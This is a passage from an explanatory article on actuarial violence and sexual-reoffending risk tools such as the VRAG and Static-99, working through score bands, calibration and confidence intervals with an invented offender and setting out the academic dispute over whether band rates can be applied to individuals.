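# Misclassification in actuarial risk bands, and what cut-offs do to individual forecasts

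## How an actuarial tool turns a person into a score, a band and a probability

An actuarial tool is a fixed procedure for estimating how likely someone is to have a particular outcome, such as a new violent offence, a return to prison or a heart attack. An assessor scores the person on a set list of items and adds up the points. The tool then converts the total into a rate, which is the share of earlier people with similar totals who went on to have the outcome. The word "actuarial" comes from insurance, where companies price policies in much the same way. Many tools divide the totals into a few ranges, called bands (or bins, categories or strata), and give everyone in a band the same rate. The score at which one band ends and the next begins is a cut-off.

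Other structured methods also give the assessor a list, but leave the weighing of the items to professional judgment. Patricia Harris writes in *What Community Supervision Officers Need to Know About Actuarial Risk Assessment* that the difference is in how the items were chosen, since an actuarial tool includes only those that correlated with the outcome when researchers followed a sample of people over a fixed period. According to *A Systematic Review of the Predictive Validity of the VRAG-R* (Au, Naeem and colleagues, 2026), criminal justice systems worldwide use more than 200 structured tools of all kinds. Judges consult them when setting bail and sentencing, parole boards when deciding on release, and American courts when deciding whether to commit a sex offender to an institution after the prison term ends. Doctors use the same kind of arithmetic to make prognoses and choose whom to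 treat.

The decision often depends on the band. US federal law requires the prison system to class every prisoner as minimum, low, medium or high risk, as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia explained in *Delorenzo v. Nunley* (2025). According to a court opinion published by FindLaw, the time credits prisoners earn count toward early release only if they have kept a minimum or low risk level, or have consistently shown that their risk is falling. Two prisoners with equal credits and scores one point apart can therefore leave prison at different times. In *Tinsley v. Carter*, before the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, a prisoner challenged the Bureau of Prisons for withholding his credits on the basis of his score. The Vermont Department of Corrections' *Vermont Assessment of Sex Offender Risk* (2001) generally recommended incarcerating offenders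 who scored in the "high" range to protect the public.

Some forensic psychologists argue that forecasts made this way are too imprecise to use on individuals. Much of the dispute is about what the numbers mean, which is easier to see in a worked example.

### One man's score

The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) was among the first actuarial tools for violence and remains one of the most common. Its developers studied 618 violent offenders from a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario. They followed the men for an average of 6.8 years after discharge and looked for new charges and convictions for violence, according to *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide* (Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues, 2014). The original VRAG has twelve items. A revised version, the VRAG-R, came out in 2013.

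Daniel, an invented offender, attacked another man in a quarrel over a parking space. An assessor scores him on the form in the State of Tennessee's *Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG)*. Daniel's father left home for good when Daniel was nine (+3). His elementary school suspended him twice for truancy, which counts as moderate trouble (+2). He drank too much as a teenager and still does, which meets two of the five alcohol criteria (0). He has never married or lived with a partner (+1). He has one arrest for shoplifting (0) and has never broken the terms of bail, probation or parole (0). He was 30 at the time of the offence (−1). A hospital treated his victim and sent him home (+1), and the victim was not a woman (+1). A clinician finds no personality disorder (−2) and no schizophrenia (+1). Daniel scores 12 on the Psychopathy Checklist, a separate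 clinical instrument (−1). The points add up to 5. Scores on this form range from −24 to +38.

Some of the weights look perverse. Daniel's total would have been three points lower if his victim had died, and four points lower if he had been diagnosed with schizophrenia. The points reflect statistical associations in the Ontario sample, not a theory of what makes people violent. But *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised* records that the developers of the VRAG-R dropped both of these weightings. The procedure fixes how the items combine, but someone still has to use judgment to diagnose a personality disorder or decide how bad the trouble at school was. Harris notes that the Psychopathy Checklist alone involves a three-hour interview.

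Next, we find Daniel's row. The counts below come from Imrey and Dawid's *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2014), and the score ranges come from Rossegger and colleagues.

| Band | VRAG score | People | Violent again | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −22 or less | 11 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | −21 to −15 | 71 | 6 | 8% |
| 3 | −14 to −8 | 101 | 12 | 12% |
| 4 | −7 to −1 | 111 | 19 | 17% |
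| 5 | 0 to +6 | 116 | 41 | 35% |
| 6 | +7 to +13 | 96 | 42 | 44% |
| 7 | +14 to +20 | 74 | 41 | 55% |
| 8 | +21 to +27 | 29 | 22 | 76% |
| 9 | +28 or more | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| All | | 618 | 192 | 31% |

(Imrey and Dawid's text twice gives the total as 608, but the rows add up to 618.)

Daniel's score of 5 puts him in band 5. Of the 116 men in that band, 41 were violent again, so his forecast is 35%. That figure is based entirely on other people's outcomes.

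Daniel's score of 5 can also lead to a different figure, because the State of Tennessee form groups the scores into three bands. His falls in "Medium", which runs from −7 to +13 and covers bands 4, 5 and 6 of the table. Of the 323 men in those bands, 102 (32%) were violent again. The lower cut-off is slightly less abrupt because assessors are instructed to write "Low to Medium" for a −8, −9 or −10. A reader who sees only "Medium" cannot tell whether the man scored −7 or +13, although the men in band 6 were violent again more than twice as often as those in band 4.

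### Terms for reading the table

The base rate is the share of the whole assessed population that has the outcome, here 192 out of 618, or 31%. Someone who knew only that Daniel came from this population would forecast 31%, so the twelve items have moved his forecast by only four points. They move it much further for a man in band 2 or band 8. A base rate applies only to one population, one outcome and one length of time. *Federal Prisons* (2026), by the congressional audit office GAO, gives a rate of about 45% for people leaving US federal prisons, but it counts any re-arrest or return to prison within three years.

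Discrimination is how well the scores rank people who have the outcome above people who do not. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which can be calculated from the table. If one of the 192 men who were violent again is paired at random with one of the 426 who were not, the violent reoffender is in the higher band 70% of the time, the same band 12% of the time, and the lower band 17% of the time. Counting each tie as half a success gives an AUC of .76. Random ranking would give .50, and perfect ranking would give 1. The ranking has been slightly weaker in later samples. Au and colleagues pooled studies of the VRAG-R and found an AUC of .72 for violent reoffending.

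Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and the rates that follow. If 100 new men are placed in band 5 and about 35 are violent again, the band's 35% is well calibrated for them. A tool can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose that in another country the men in every band reoffended at half the rate in the table. The bands would still be in the right order, but Daniel's 35% should be about 18%. Researchers check calibration far less often than ranking. All 15 studies that Au and colleagues reviewed reported an AUC, but only two reported a standard test of calibration.

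The 116 men in band 5 are a sample, and another 116 men with the same scores would very likely have produced a somewhat different share who were violent again. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. For band 5, the 95% interval runs from 27% to 44%. For band 9, where all nine men were violent again, it runs from 70% to 100%, so the true rate may be well below 100%. The "95%" describes the method. If researchers drew many samples and built an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate among all the men who score in that band. According to Imrey and Dawid, quadrupling the sample size roughly halves the width of the interval. The interval is a range for the rate in a population and doesn't limit what Daniel will do.

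An action threshold is the probability at or above which a decision maker thinks acting is worth the harm it may do. A parole board might refuse release at 50% or more. In the table, this rule would detain the 112 men in bands 7, 8 and 9, 72 of whom were violent again. It would release Daniel. A second board might consider one new violent offence as bad as three needless detentions. The expected harms of releasing and detaining are then equal at 25%, so this board would detain Daniel on the same forecast.

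### Three things called "misclassification"

Writers on risk assessment use "misclassification" for at least three different things, and each of them can happen without the others.

A band error occurs when a scoring mistake puts someone in a different band from the one correct scoring would give. Suppose Daniel's file is missing a page that records a breach of probation. The breach is worth three points, so his correct total is 8, and he belongs in band 6, at 44%. His recorded band is wrong whatever he does next. It is still wrong if the first board releases him, as it would have with the correct score, and he never hurts anyone. It would also be wrong if all correctly scored men within each band had exactly the same risk.

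Within-band difference can occur without anyone making a mistake. If we ignore the missing page and assume Daniel's 5 is correct, he has the same score as Peter, whose 5 is also correct but who has had a stroke since his offence and can no longer walk. None of the twelve items covers that, so both men get 35%, though few people would think them equally likely to attack someone. Grouping scores adds to the problem by putting a man with 0 and a man with 6 in the same row. If the first board releases Daniel and Peter and both live peacefully, there has been no band error and no wrong call about the outcome, but the two men still differed in risk when they were released.

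The last kind, outcome error, depends on what happens afterwards. It is a false positive when a rule flags someone and the event does not happen, and a false negative when the rule does not flag someone and the event happens. Suppose Luis is one of the 74 men in band 7, has a correct score of 16, and was not violent again. A 50% threshold flags him, so he is a false positive. He would be one even if every man in band 7 had a risk of exactly 55%, because each would still have a 45% chance of not being violent again. Across the whole table, a 50% threshold produces 40 false positives and 120 false negatives, which perfect scoring alone would not prevent.

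### A risk and an outcome

Suppose Daniel's score is correct and he attacks somebody a year after his release. Neither that attack nor ten peaceful years would refute the 35% forecast, which implies that among many men with scores like his, about 35 in 100 will be violent again. His own row of the table contains 41 men who were violent again and 75 who were not. A single case can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, so evidence against a 35% forecast has to come from a group. If 1,000 new men scored in band 5 and only 150 were violent again, the figure would be wrong for that population.

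Imrey and Dawid separate three ideas that the word "risk" tends to blur. Group risk is the long-run share of people in a band, or with a given score, who have the outcome. Individualized risk, such as Daniel's 35%, is a group risk applied to a new person who shares the group's characteristics. Individual risk would be a probability belonging to Daniel alone, with his own temper, friends and luck. Imrey and Dawid point out that everyday phrases such as "her risk" invite confusion because they are used to describe one person with a number that came from a reference group.

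Their example of why the difference matters uses two imaginary populations. In one, every person has a 60% risk of reoffending. In the other, 60% of the people are certain to reoffend and the other 40% never will. If a researcher draws two people at random from either population, the chance that both reoffend is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The chance that exactly one does is 48%, and the chance that neither does is 16%. Although the individual risks differ, the two populations give the same probabilities for samples of any size, so long as the researcher sees one outcome per person.

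In band 5 of the VRAG table, 41 men were violent and 75 were not. These counts are equally consistent with every man having had a 35% risk and with 41 men having been certain to be violent and 75 certain not to be. Observing the same men repeatedly would distinguish the two cases, because men whose outcomes were fixed would give the same result every time, while men with a 35% risk would be violent only some of the time. Doctors can do this with migraines or epileptic seizures, which recur in the same patient, but Imrey and Dawid note that it is neither possible nor desirable for violent reoffending.

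## Why critics say band errors make individual forecasts unusable

Daniel's 35% came from what 116 other men did after their release. The forensic psychologists Stephen Hart and David Cooke and the statistician Christine Michie argued that such a figure is too uncertain to decide what happens to Daniel. They opened the dispute in 2007 with *Precision of Actuarial Risk Assessment Instruments*, in which they calculated margins of error for the VRAG and the Static-99, a ten-item tool for predicting sexual reoffending. They found the margins substantial for groups, and thought those for individuals so wide that the results became "virtually meaningless".

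The critics began by separating two kinds of error. Group error is the sampling uncertainty in a band's rate. Individual error is the uncertainty about whether one person will be violent, and they argued that it must be considerably larger. For example, if 54% of 500 voters in a poll intend to vote for Smith, a forecaster can be reasonably confident that Smith will win. The best guess about any one voter is also a vote for Smith, but that guess will be wrong almost half the time.

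### Overlapping bands

For group error, they used a formula that the statistician E. B. Wilson published in 1927. Let p be the share of a band who reoffended and n the number of people in the band. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. The two ends of the interval are then:

( p + z²/2n ± z √[ p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ] ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

Of the 107 offenders who scored 0 on the Static-99, 14 committed another sexual offence within 15 years, so p is 13%. The formula gives an interval from 8% to 21%. Imrey and Dawid calculate that with 100,000 offenders and the same rate, the interval would run only from 12.8% to 13.2%.

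The table gives the critics' intervals for each Static-99 score. The last column contains the results of the same formula when n is 1.

| Static-99 score | People | Rate | Interval for the group | Interval with n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107 | 13% | 8–21% | 0–84% |
| 1 | 150 | 7% | 4–12% | 0–82% |
| 2 | 204 | 16% | 12–22% | 1–85% |
| 3 | 206 | 19% | 14–25% | 1–86% |
| 4 | 190 | 36% | 30–43% | 3–91% |
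| 5 | 100 | 40% | 31–50% | 4–92% |
| 6 or more | 129 | 52% | 43–60% | 6–95% |

The critics treated two bands as indistinguishable when their group intervals overlapped. Under that rule, the seven Static-99 bands reduce to two groups (scores of 0 to 3 and scores of 4 or more), and the nine VRAG bands reduce to three (bands 1 to 4, bands 5 to 7, and bands 8 and 9). Daniel, in band 5, would share a group with men in band 7, 55% of whom were violent again. The critics concluded that an expert may not even be able to say with much certainty that one man is riskier than another.

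The critics' groups are less clear-cut than they sound. The intervals for Static-99 scores of 1 and 3 don't overlap, although the critics put both scores in the low group. On the VRAG, the intervals for bands 7 and 8 overlap, so there is no gap between the "moderate" and "high" groups. But the intervals do show how little data some bands rest on, such as VRAG band 9, which had nine men.

### A sample of one

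Hart and colleagues also wanted a margin of error for one person. They thought the best method was to fit a statistical model, such as a logistic regression, to the original data and calculate the margin from that. The developers of the two tools had not built them this way, so the critics used a procedure they themselves called ad hoc. They kept each band's rate and set n to 1 in Wilson's formula.

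For the offenders who scored 0 on the Static-99, p is still 0.13. The first part of the formula, p + z²/2n, is 0.13 + 1.92, or 2.05. The sum under the square root is 0.113 + 0.960, or 1.073. Its root, 1.036, multiplied by 1.96 is 2.03. The divisor is 1 + 3.84, or 4.84. The interval therefore runs from 0.02 ÷ 4.84, which is less than 0.5%, to 4.08 ÷ 4.84, or 84%.

The same procedure gives Daniel an interval of 3% to 91%. Across the VRAG, the individual intervals were between 79 and 89 percentage points wide, and each band's interval overlapped with all the others. The critics guaranteed this overlap by setting n to 1, regardless of how the offenders behaved. A band in which nobody reoffended gets an interval of 0% to 79%, and a band in which everybody did gets 21% to 100%. The interval for any rate in between also contains the range from 21% to 79%.

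The critics explained the idea with a card game. A dealer deals one card from an ordinary deck, and the player wins unless it is a diamond, so the chance of winning is 75%. The formula gives an interval of 74% to 76% for 10,000 deals, 66% to 82% for 100 deals, and 12% to 99% for a single deal. They concluded that the player can't be confident of winning or losing the next deal. That is true, but the chance of winning is still exactly 75%, so the wide interval can't be a range for that chance. Yet the critics described their intervals for offenders as ranges for the probability that a man will reoffend.

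They expected objections to the procedure and offered two defences. The first was that it gave results very similar to those of logistic regression when they tried it on several of their own data sets. The second was that they saw only two alternatives, which were to admit that nobody can calculate the margin of error for existing tools or to build new tools that allow the calculation.

Mossman and Sellke wrote that the procedure in Hart, Michie and Cooke's paper served only to "pile nonsense on top of meaninglessness". In their 2007 reply, the three admitted the conceptual and statistical problems but said they had no choice, because the developers of the risk models had used methods that left no proper way to do the calculation. They argued that their conclusion still held, because if the margins of error are not large, they are unknown or incalculable, and an expert should not take such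 a forecast to court. They urged developers to rebuild their models or release the data so that others could.

The reply also considered giving Daniel the interval of his band, 27% to 44%. The critics said this is legitimate only if the tool sorts people with perfect accuracy into natural, separate categories, so that everyone in a band has the same risk. They wrote that nobody believes the tools do this, including the people who build them. Peter, who can no longer walk, could have a risk far below 27% even if the band's average were exactly 35%. This is the strongest part of the critics' case, and Imrey and Dawid, who reject the individual intervals altogether, agree with it.

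### A different assessor, a different band

The argument so far assumes that Daniel's score is correct. The 2007 paper noted that Wilson's formula also depends on assessors putting everyone in the right band, and that the little published evidence on agreement between clinicians suggested that they do not. If so, the true margins would be even larger than the calculated ones, or impossible to calculate. Cooke and Michie developed this point into a separate argument in 2010.

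A score comes from one assessment by one person on one occasion. Suppose a second assessor reads Daniel's file and scores him 7 instead of 5, which moves him to band 6 and raises his forecast from 35% to 44%. A third assessor reads the same file, is more lenient on several items, and scores him −1, which puts him in band 4 with a forecast of 17%. Each forecast also has its own sampling error, so the group intervals for the three bands together stretch from 11% to 54%. A court that sees only one report cannot tell that another assessor might have produced a different forecast.

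Cooke and Michie worked with the revised Psychopathy Checklist (PCL-R), which suits this argument because a clinician has to judge traits such as callousness. Assessors can disagree badly on it. In a Belgian forensic sample scored by different raters in prison and in hospital, agreement on total scores was only .42, where 1 is perfect, according to Palo Alto University. The damage to a forecast depends on how often such disagreement moves people across a cut-off. Defenders add that the people in the original samples were scored just as imperfectly, so the published rates already include the effect.

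The 2010 paper also had a new way of calculating individual margins, to replace the sample of one. As Imrey and Dawid describe the data, Cooke and Michie had a PCL-R score for each of 255 offenders and a record of whether a court had later sent him back to prison for violence. They borrowed a standard formula for predicting a new measurement from a straight-line relationship, such as a man's weight from his height. If x is the new man's height, the formula is:

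B₀ + B₁x ± t √[ σ² ( 1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/SS ) ]

The first part, B₀ + B₁x, is the average weight of men of that height. The symbol σ stands for how much individual men differ from that average, x̄ for the average height in the sample, and SS for the spread of heights. With a large sample, t is about 2. As researchers measure more men, 1/n and the term after it shrink towards zero, but the 1 does not change. A large study can therefore estimate the average weight of men who are 1.7 metres tall precisely, but the weight of the next such man remains almost as hard to predict. For Scottish men of that height, Cooke and Michie's best estimate was 78 kg, with 95% of them between 61 and 95 kg.

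To apply this to reoffending, Cooke and Michie calculated the same kind of interval on a scale with no upper or lower limit, then converted its ends into probabilities. On that scale, −3 corresponds to about 5%, 0 to 50% and 3 to about 95%. Mossman (2015) reports in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* that the intervals again covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. Cooke and Michie argued that a larger sample would not narrow them. This claim is much stronger than a complaint about small bands, and it depends on treating reconviction like weight. Imrey and Dawid object that a man's weight can lie anywhere around the average, whereas he is either reconvicted or not, so σ has no meaning here.

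### A student in Glasgow

Cooke (2010), in *More prejudicial than probative?*, presented the critics' argument to Scottish lawyers with an example from his own practice. A 19-year-old student was accused of a sexual offence against a girl of 12. A social worker rated him "high risk" and a psychologist rated him "low risk", so the sheriff asked Cooke for an opinion.

The social worker had used the Risk Matrix 2000 and followed the manual correctly. The tool first scores a person's age and earlier court appearances. The student had no earlier appearances, but being between 18 and 24 was enough to make him "medium risk". The next step checks for four aggravating factors, and two of them moved him up to "high". One was that he had never lived with a partner for two years, which is not unusual at 19. The other was that the victim was a stranger. The two had been in contact by phone for four or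 five weeks but had not met before the offence, so a debatable answer on one item helped to decide his band.

The report implied a 26% chance of sexual reoffending within five years. Cooke estimated the interval for the group at 19% to 34%, and for the student himself at 2% to 88%. He argued that a judge who hears only "26%" gets an illusion of certainty. Numbers are also memorable, and later judgments shift towards them even when the judge has detailed evidence pointing the other way, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

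Cooke also told the lawyers that users of these tools commit the fallacy of division, which is to assume that what is true of a group is true of each member. People in the high band generally reoffend more than people in the low band, but it doesn't follow that Bill from the high band will reoffend sooner or more often than Brian from the low one. Cooke is right that this doesn't follow, but an expert who says only that Bill is more likely to reoffend isn't claiming that it does. Cooke also rejected the comparison with insurance. He argued that an insurer's profit depends on how many of its customers die, so it doesn't need to know which ones will, whereas a court is interested only in the person in front of it.

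Some practitioners told Cooke that they used the tools only as a first screen, to pick out people who needed a fuller assessment. He replied that a good screen requires a far stronger link between score and outcome. In medicine, even when people in the top fifth of scores have 200 times the odds of disease of those in the bottom fifth, a screen that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people finds only 56% of the sick. The nearest equivalent odds ratio he could calculate for the Risk Matrix 2000, comparing the top and bottom quarters, was 14.6. Cooke called the gap "several orders of magnitude", but it is only slightly more than one. He also pointed to a Scottish study in which four offenders received life sentences for new crimes after the tool had rated three of them medium risk and one low. Four cases are too few to judge a tool by, though offenders who go on to commit crimes this serious are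 the ones it is most important for a screen to identify.

### Ninety sex offenders

In 2013 Hart and Cooke answered the complaint about improvised methods by building their own tool with logistic regression. They had data on 90 Canadian men convicted of sexual crimes and followed for an average of 4.2 years. Sixteen had "failed", meaning a new investigation, charge or conviction for a sexual offence. The model estimated each man's probability of failure from his scores in four areas of the Sexual Violence Risk-20, a structured checklist. Hart and Cooke then classed a third of the men as high-risk and the rest as low-risk.

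The new tool ranked people about as well as established tools, with an AUC of .72. It placed people in a high-risk group, of whom 33% failed, and a low-risk group, of whom 10% failed, which gives an odds ratio of 4.5. Because the groups were small, the 95% intervals for these rates are wide. They run from about 16% to 50% for the high-risk group and from about 2% to 18% for the low-risk group, so they barely overlap.

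Hart and Cooke gave each of the 90 men a forecast with its own 95% interval. Only one man's risk was significantly higher than the overall rate of 18%, according to the blog post *Showdown looming over predictive accuracy of actuarials* (2013). Within each of the two groups, all the intervals overlapped. Hart and Cooke concluded that it was "virtually impossible" to make meaningful distinctions between the men. They thought searching for better statistical techniques was a waste of time because they believed the uncertainty lay in violence itself.

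The study can't support such a broad conclusion. A model with four predictors and 16 failures would give imprecise forecasts even if violence were fairly predictable, and Imrey and Dawid point out that these particular intervals narrow as the sample grows. The VRAG sample had twelve times as many failures, with 192 men who were violent again.

### The argument in steps

Across the three papers, the case comes to this:

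1. A court or parole board has to decide about one person, so it needs to know how uncertain the forecast is for that person.
2. A tool supplies the rate for a band. People in the band differ in risk, so the margin of error for the band's rate is not a margin for any one of them.
3. The band is itself uncertain, because another assessor or another day could have produced a different score and a different rate.
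4. Attempts to calculate a margin for one person give a range that covers almost every possible probability. If those calculations are invalid, the margin is unknown.
5. An expert should not base a grave decision on a number whose margin of error is huge or unknown.
6. Experts should therefore not use these tools to state the probability that a particular person will be violent.

This argument holds even if the critics misused a formula, because they are equally willing to say that the margin is unknown. It also doesn't require band errors to be common, since Daniel and Peter would still share a forecast if every assessor gave Daniel a 5. But it does depend on its first step. If a parole board can reasonably base its decision on the best available probability without a margin for the individual, the rest of the argument matters much less.

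### What the critics would do instead

In 2007 the critics still accepted that an agency might use the tools to decide how often an officer sees someone or who gets priority for treatment, since mistakes there do less harm and the benefit comes from the overall result. They said that before a tool's forecasts could be useful for individuals, each band should contain many people and the bands' rates should be far apart, for example 10% or less, 50%, and 90% or more. They noted that social scientists typically use groups of 500 or more. No band of the VRAG or the Static-99 has that many people.

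The critics rejected the compromise of starting with the tool's figure and letting a clinician adjust it. They wrote that there was no evidence such adjustments improve accuracy, and that it makes no sense to fudge a statistical result out of personal preference.

Cooke recommends structured professional judgment, in which the assessor works through a list of factors that research has linked to violence but decides how much each one matters in each case. Hart and Cooke likewise wanted professionals to know the research and then consider all the circumstances, even those that no item covers, which would include Peter's stroke. *Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients* provides some evidence for the approach, since clinicians' final judgments using a checklist called the HCR-20 added predictive information beyond the item scores alone. But those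 clinicians could not have put a valid margin of error on an individual either. Imrey and Dawid argue that anyone who insists on such a margin would have to give up every kind of risk assessment.

Hart and Cooke found it hard to see how actuarial tools could meet the *Daubert* standard for scientific evidence when the margins of error for individuals are "large, unknown, or incalculable". Under that standard, which the US Supreme Court set in 1993, judges consider whether researchers can test the method and have reviewed it, and whether it has a known error rate. Cooke told Scottish lawyers that, from a scientific perspective, using the tools on individuals was more prejudicial than probative, meaning that it was more likely to mislead a court than to inform it. He asked whether defence lawyers who left such evidence unchallenged were failing their clients.

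Some professionals accepted this argument. Mossman records that DeClue and Zavodny advised their colleagues in forensic mental health not to report estimates of individual risk. Reviewers whose work the BMJ (2012) publicized reached a similar view after checking how often forecasts came true. They found that 52% of people whom tools had rated at moderate or high risk of committing any offence went on to commit one. They concluded that the tools could roughly classify groups but could not safely determine an individual's prognosis.

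Scottish judges were harder to convince. In *HMA v Currie* (2008), the appeal court held that the trial judge was entitled to rely on a Risk Matrix 2000 assessment, which it described as regularly and widely used. Cooke knew of one exception, the case of Lord Watson, who had been convicted of fire-raising. An assessor had scored him on the LSI-R, a tool developed on Canadian prisoners with an average age of about 27. Lord Watson was 56, was not Canadian and had never been to prison before. The appeal court accepted that Cooke's report cast doubt on the assessment.

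## Why defenders say band errors are already counted in the forecast

The critics treat misplacement as a source of error on top of the sampling error in a band's rate. Imrey and Dawid answer that the rate already includes it. The assessors who scored the 618 Ontario offenders also made mistakes, so some of the 116 men recorded in band 5 presumably belonged in band 4 or band 6, but the band's rate still counts them. The 35% is therefore the rate among men whom an assessor recorded in band 5, rightly or wrongly, and an assessor has now recorded Daniel there too.

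Imrey and Dawid describe the forecast as the product of two stages, both affected by chance. An assessor scores an offender once, and the score puts him in a band. Researchers then observe whether he is violent again. On this view, a band is everyone who received those scores, and its rate is the long-run share of such people who are violent again, regardless of how many a second assessor would have placed in a different band.

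### Two groups and a 20% error

Suppose 1,000 offenders each have a 10% risk of a new violent offence and another 1,000 each have a 50% risk. A tool has a low band for the first group and a high band for the second, but assessors put 20% of each group in the wrong band. The low band then holds 800 low-risk people, of whom 80 reoffend, and 200 high-risk people, of whom 100 reoffend, so its reoffending rate is 18%. The high band holds 800 high-risk people, of whom 400 reoffend, and 200 low-risk people, of whom 20 reoffend, so its rate is 42%.

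The published rates of 18% and 42% are correct forecasts for new people, as long as the new assessors make the same mistakes equally often, even though nobody in this population has either risk. The errors narrowed the gap between the bands from 40 points to the 24 in the published rates.

Now suppose a busy prison system adopts the tool, and its assessors misplace 40% of each group. The low band's true rate rises to 26% and the high band's falls to 34%, so the manual's figures of 18% and 42% are no longer correct.

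| Share of each group in the wrong band | Rate in the low band | Rate in the high band | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 50% | .74 |
| 20% | 18% | 42% | .64 |
| 40% | 26% | 34% | .55 |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | .50 |

More careful scoring would also make the manual wrong. If assessors stopped making mistakes, the low band's rate would be 10% and the high band's 50%, so the manual's 18% would be too high and its 42% too low. A change in the direction of the mistakes would make it wrong too. Suppose cautious staff put 40% of the low-risk group in the high band but never put a high-risk person in the low one. The low band's rate would fall to 10% and the high band's to 39%, so the manual's rates would be too high for both bands.

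The defence therefore depends on the errors made when the instrument is used resembling those made when it was developed. Imrey and Dawid say that the variability is equally present in both, but they give no measurements.

In an earlier reply to critics, *Shall evidence-based risk assessment be abandoned?* (2008), three of the VRAG's developers, Harris, Rice and Quinsey, argued that the right statistic for misplacement is the standard error of measurement, which expresses how much one person's score would vary over repeated assessments. For the VRAG, they said, it implies a probability below 5% that a score is wrong by more than one band. But that figure leaves out one-band errors, which can result from much smaller scoring errors and still change the forecast. Most VRAG bands are seven points wide, so a man whose correct score is 3, in the middle of band 5, would have to be scored 11 points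 too high or too low to land two bands away. A man whose correct score is 6 would land in the next band if he were scored one point too high. Moving up one band from band 5 changes the forecast from 35% to 44%, and moving down one changes it to 17%.

They also cited more than 40 evaluations of the VRAG and a sister tool, covering about 8,000 people in seven countries. The observed rates usually did not differ significantly from the published ones. This is the right kind of test, because extra errors in use would pull the bands' rates together, as in the last rows of the table. But a real difference can easily fail to reach statistical significance in a small study. For example, if 44% of 50 men in Daniel's band were violent again, instead of 35%, the difference would not be significant. Imrey and Dawid also cite a review suggesting that studies by a tool's own developers bias this literature.

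### What the errors still cost

Even when the stated rates are right, band errors make decisions worse. Suppose a parole board detains everyone in the high band. With perfect scoring, 500 of the 1,000 people it detains would have reoffended. With 20% of each group misplaced, only 420 would have, so the board detains 80 more people needlessly and releases 80 more who reoffend. A board that detains only people with a forecast of 45% or above would detain the high band under perfect scoring, but nobody under the 42% forecast that accounts for the errors.

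Imrey and Dawid accept that a tool free of such variability would probably predict better. But they argue that a tool's published results already include the effect of this variability, so it doesn't make the tool worse than those results. The VRAG achieved its AUC of .76 in the original sample with the assessors' mistakes included.

The harm to the misplaced person is harder to defend. In the example, 200 people with a 10% risk sit in the high band, and each gets a forecast of 42%, more than four times his actual risk. A court that cannot tell which 200 they are has no better figure to use. But once one of them proves the mistake, the court knows that his risk is 10%. Even the low band's 18% would be too high for him, because that rate allows for high-risk people placed there by mistake, and he has shown that he isn't one. A known error should therefore be corrected even when the band's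 rate already allows for errors. If the missing page of Daniel's file turns up, his assessor should rescore him.

This also bears on Cooke and Michie's complaint that three assessors could give the same man three forecasts, such as 17%, 35% and 44%. All three assessors can be well calibrated. Two weather forecasters may give different chances of rain for tomorrow, yet over the year it may rain on 30% of the days for which each says 30%. Dawid (2014) concludes in *On Individual Risk* that an individual's risk is always relative to some body of information. Three assessors' scores together provide more information than one. Disagreement between assessors is a good reason to obtain a second score before a serious decision, although a rate calculated from single scores won't be exactly right for an average of two.

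### Narrower intervals for the bands

The critics had also objected that the bands' rates were too imprecise to tell most bands apart. They had calculated each interval from one band alone, as if the men in bands 4 and 6 could say nothing about band 5. But on the VRAG the rate rises at every step, and there is good reason to expect it to. Imrey and Dawid used that information by fitting a logistic regression to the whole table. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds of violence rises by the same amount from each band to the next:

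ln( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b × band

For the VRAG, b is about 0.61, so the odds in each band are about 1.8 times those in the band below. The refitted intervals are mostly much narrower.

| VRAG band | Observed rate | Critics' 95% interval | Refitted 95% interval | Refitted 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0–26% | 2–6% | 3–5% |
| 2 | 8% | 4–17% | 5–10% | 5–9% |
| 3 | 12% | 7–20% | 9–16% | 10–14% |
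| 4 | 17% | 11–25% | 16–24% | 17–22% |
| 5 | 35% | 27–44% | 27–35% | 28–34% |
| 6 | 44% | 34–54% | 40–51% | 42–49% |
| 7 | 55% | 44–66% | 53–67% | 56–65% |
| 8 | 76% | 58–88% | 66–80% | 68–78% |
| 9 | 100% | 70–100% | 76–89% | 79–88% |

Applying the critics' overlap rule to the refitted 95% intervals separates the VRAG bands into five groups (bands 1 to 3, band 4, band 5, band 6, and bands 7 to 9), compared with the three the critics found. It separates the Static-99 bands into four groups, compared with the critics' two. At 80% confidence, almost every band on both tools is distinct from the others, though an 80% interval misses the true rate one time in five.

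The extra precision depends on the assumption that risk rises steadily with score. The fitted curve puts Daniel's band at 31%, and the band's observed rate of 35% is at the very top of the refitted interval. The fit is looser for the Static-99, where four of the seven observed rates fall outside their refitted 95% intervals. Of the men who scored 0, 13% reoffended, but the refitted interval runs from 5% to 10%. These men reoffended more often than men who scored 1, which a curve that has to rise can't reproduce. The reversal may be due to chance, or the lowest scores may really be out of order.

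The overlap rule is too strict. The critics put VRAG bands 5 and 7 in the same group because their intervals overlap by a fraction of a percentage point. But the rates in the two bands were 41 of 116 men and 41 of 74. If the true rates were equal, a difference that large would appear in only about one sample in a hundred. Larger samples would also narrow every interval, whichever method produced it, until bands with different true rates no longer overlapped.

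### No interval for one man

Imrey and Dawid think no calculation could have produced the individual intervals. They give three reasons why Wilson's formula fails when n is 1.

One objection is that no real observation could produce these numbers. Keeping the rate at 13% while reducing the sample to one person would require 13% of a man to reoffend. Imrey and Dawid illustrate this with a disembodied arm that beats a lover while the rest of the attacker reads the morning paper.

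The formula also relies on an approximation that breaks down in tiny samples. Suppose a man's true risk is 20%, and a researcher applies the formula to his single outcome. If he does not reoffend, the interval is 0% to 79%, which contains the true risk. If he does reoffend, the interval is 21% to 100%, which excludes it. The supposed 95% interval therefore contains the true risk only 80% of the time.

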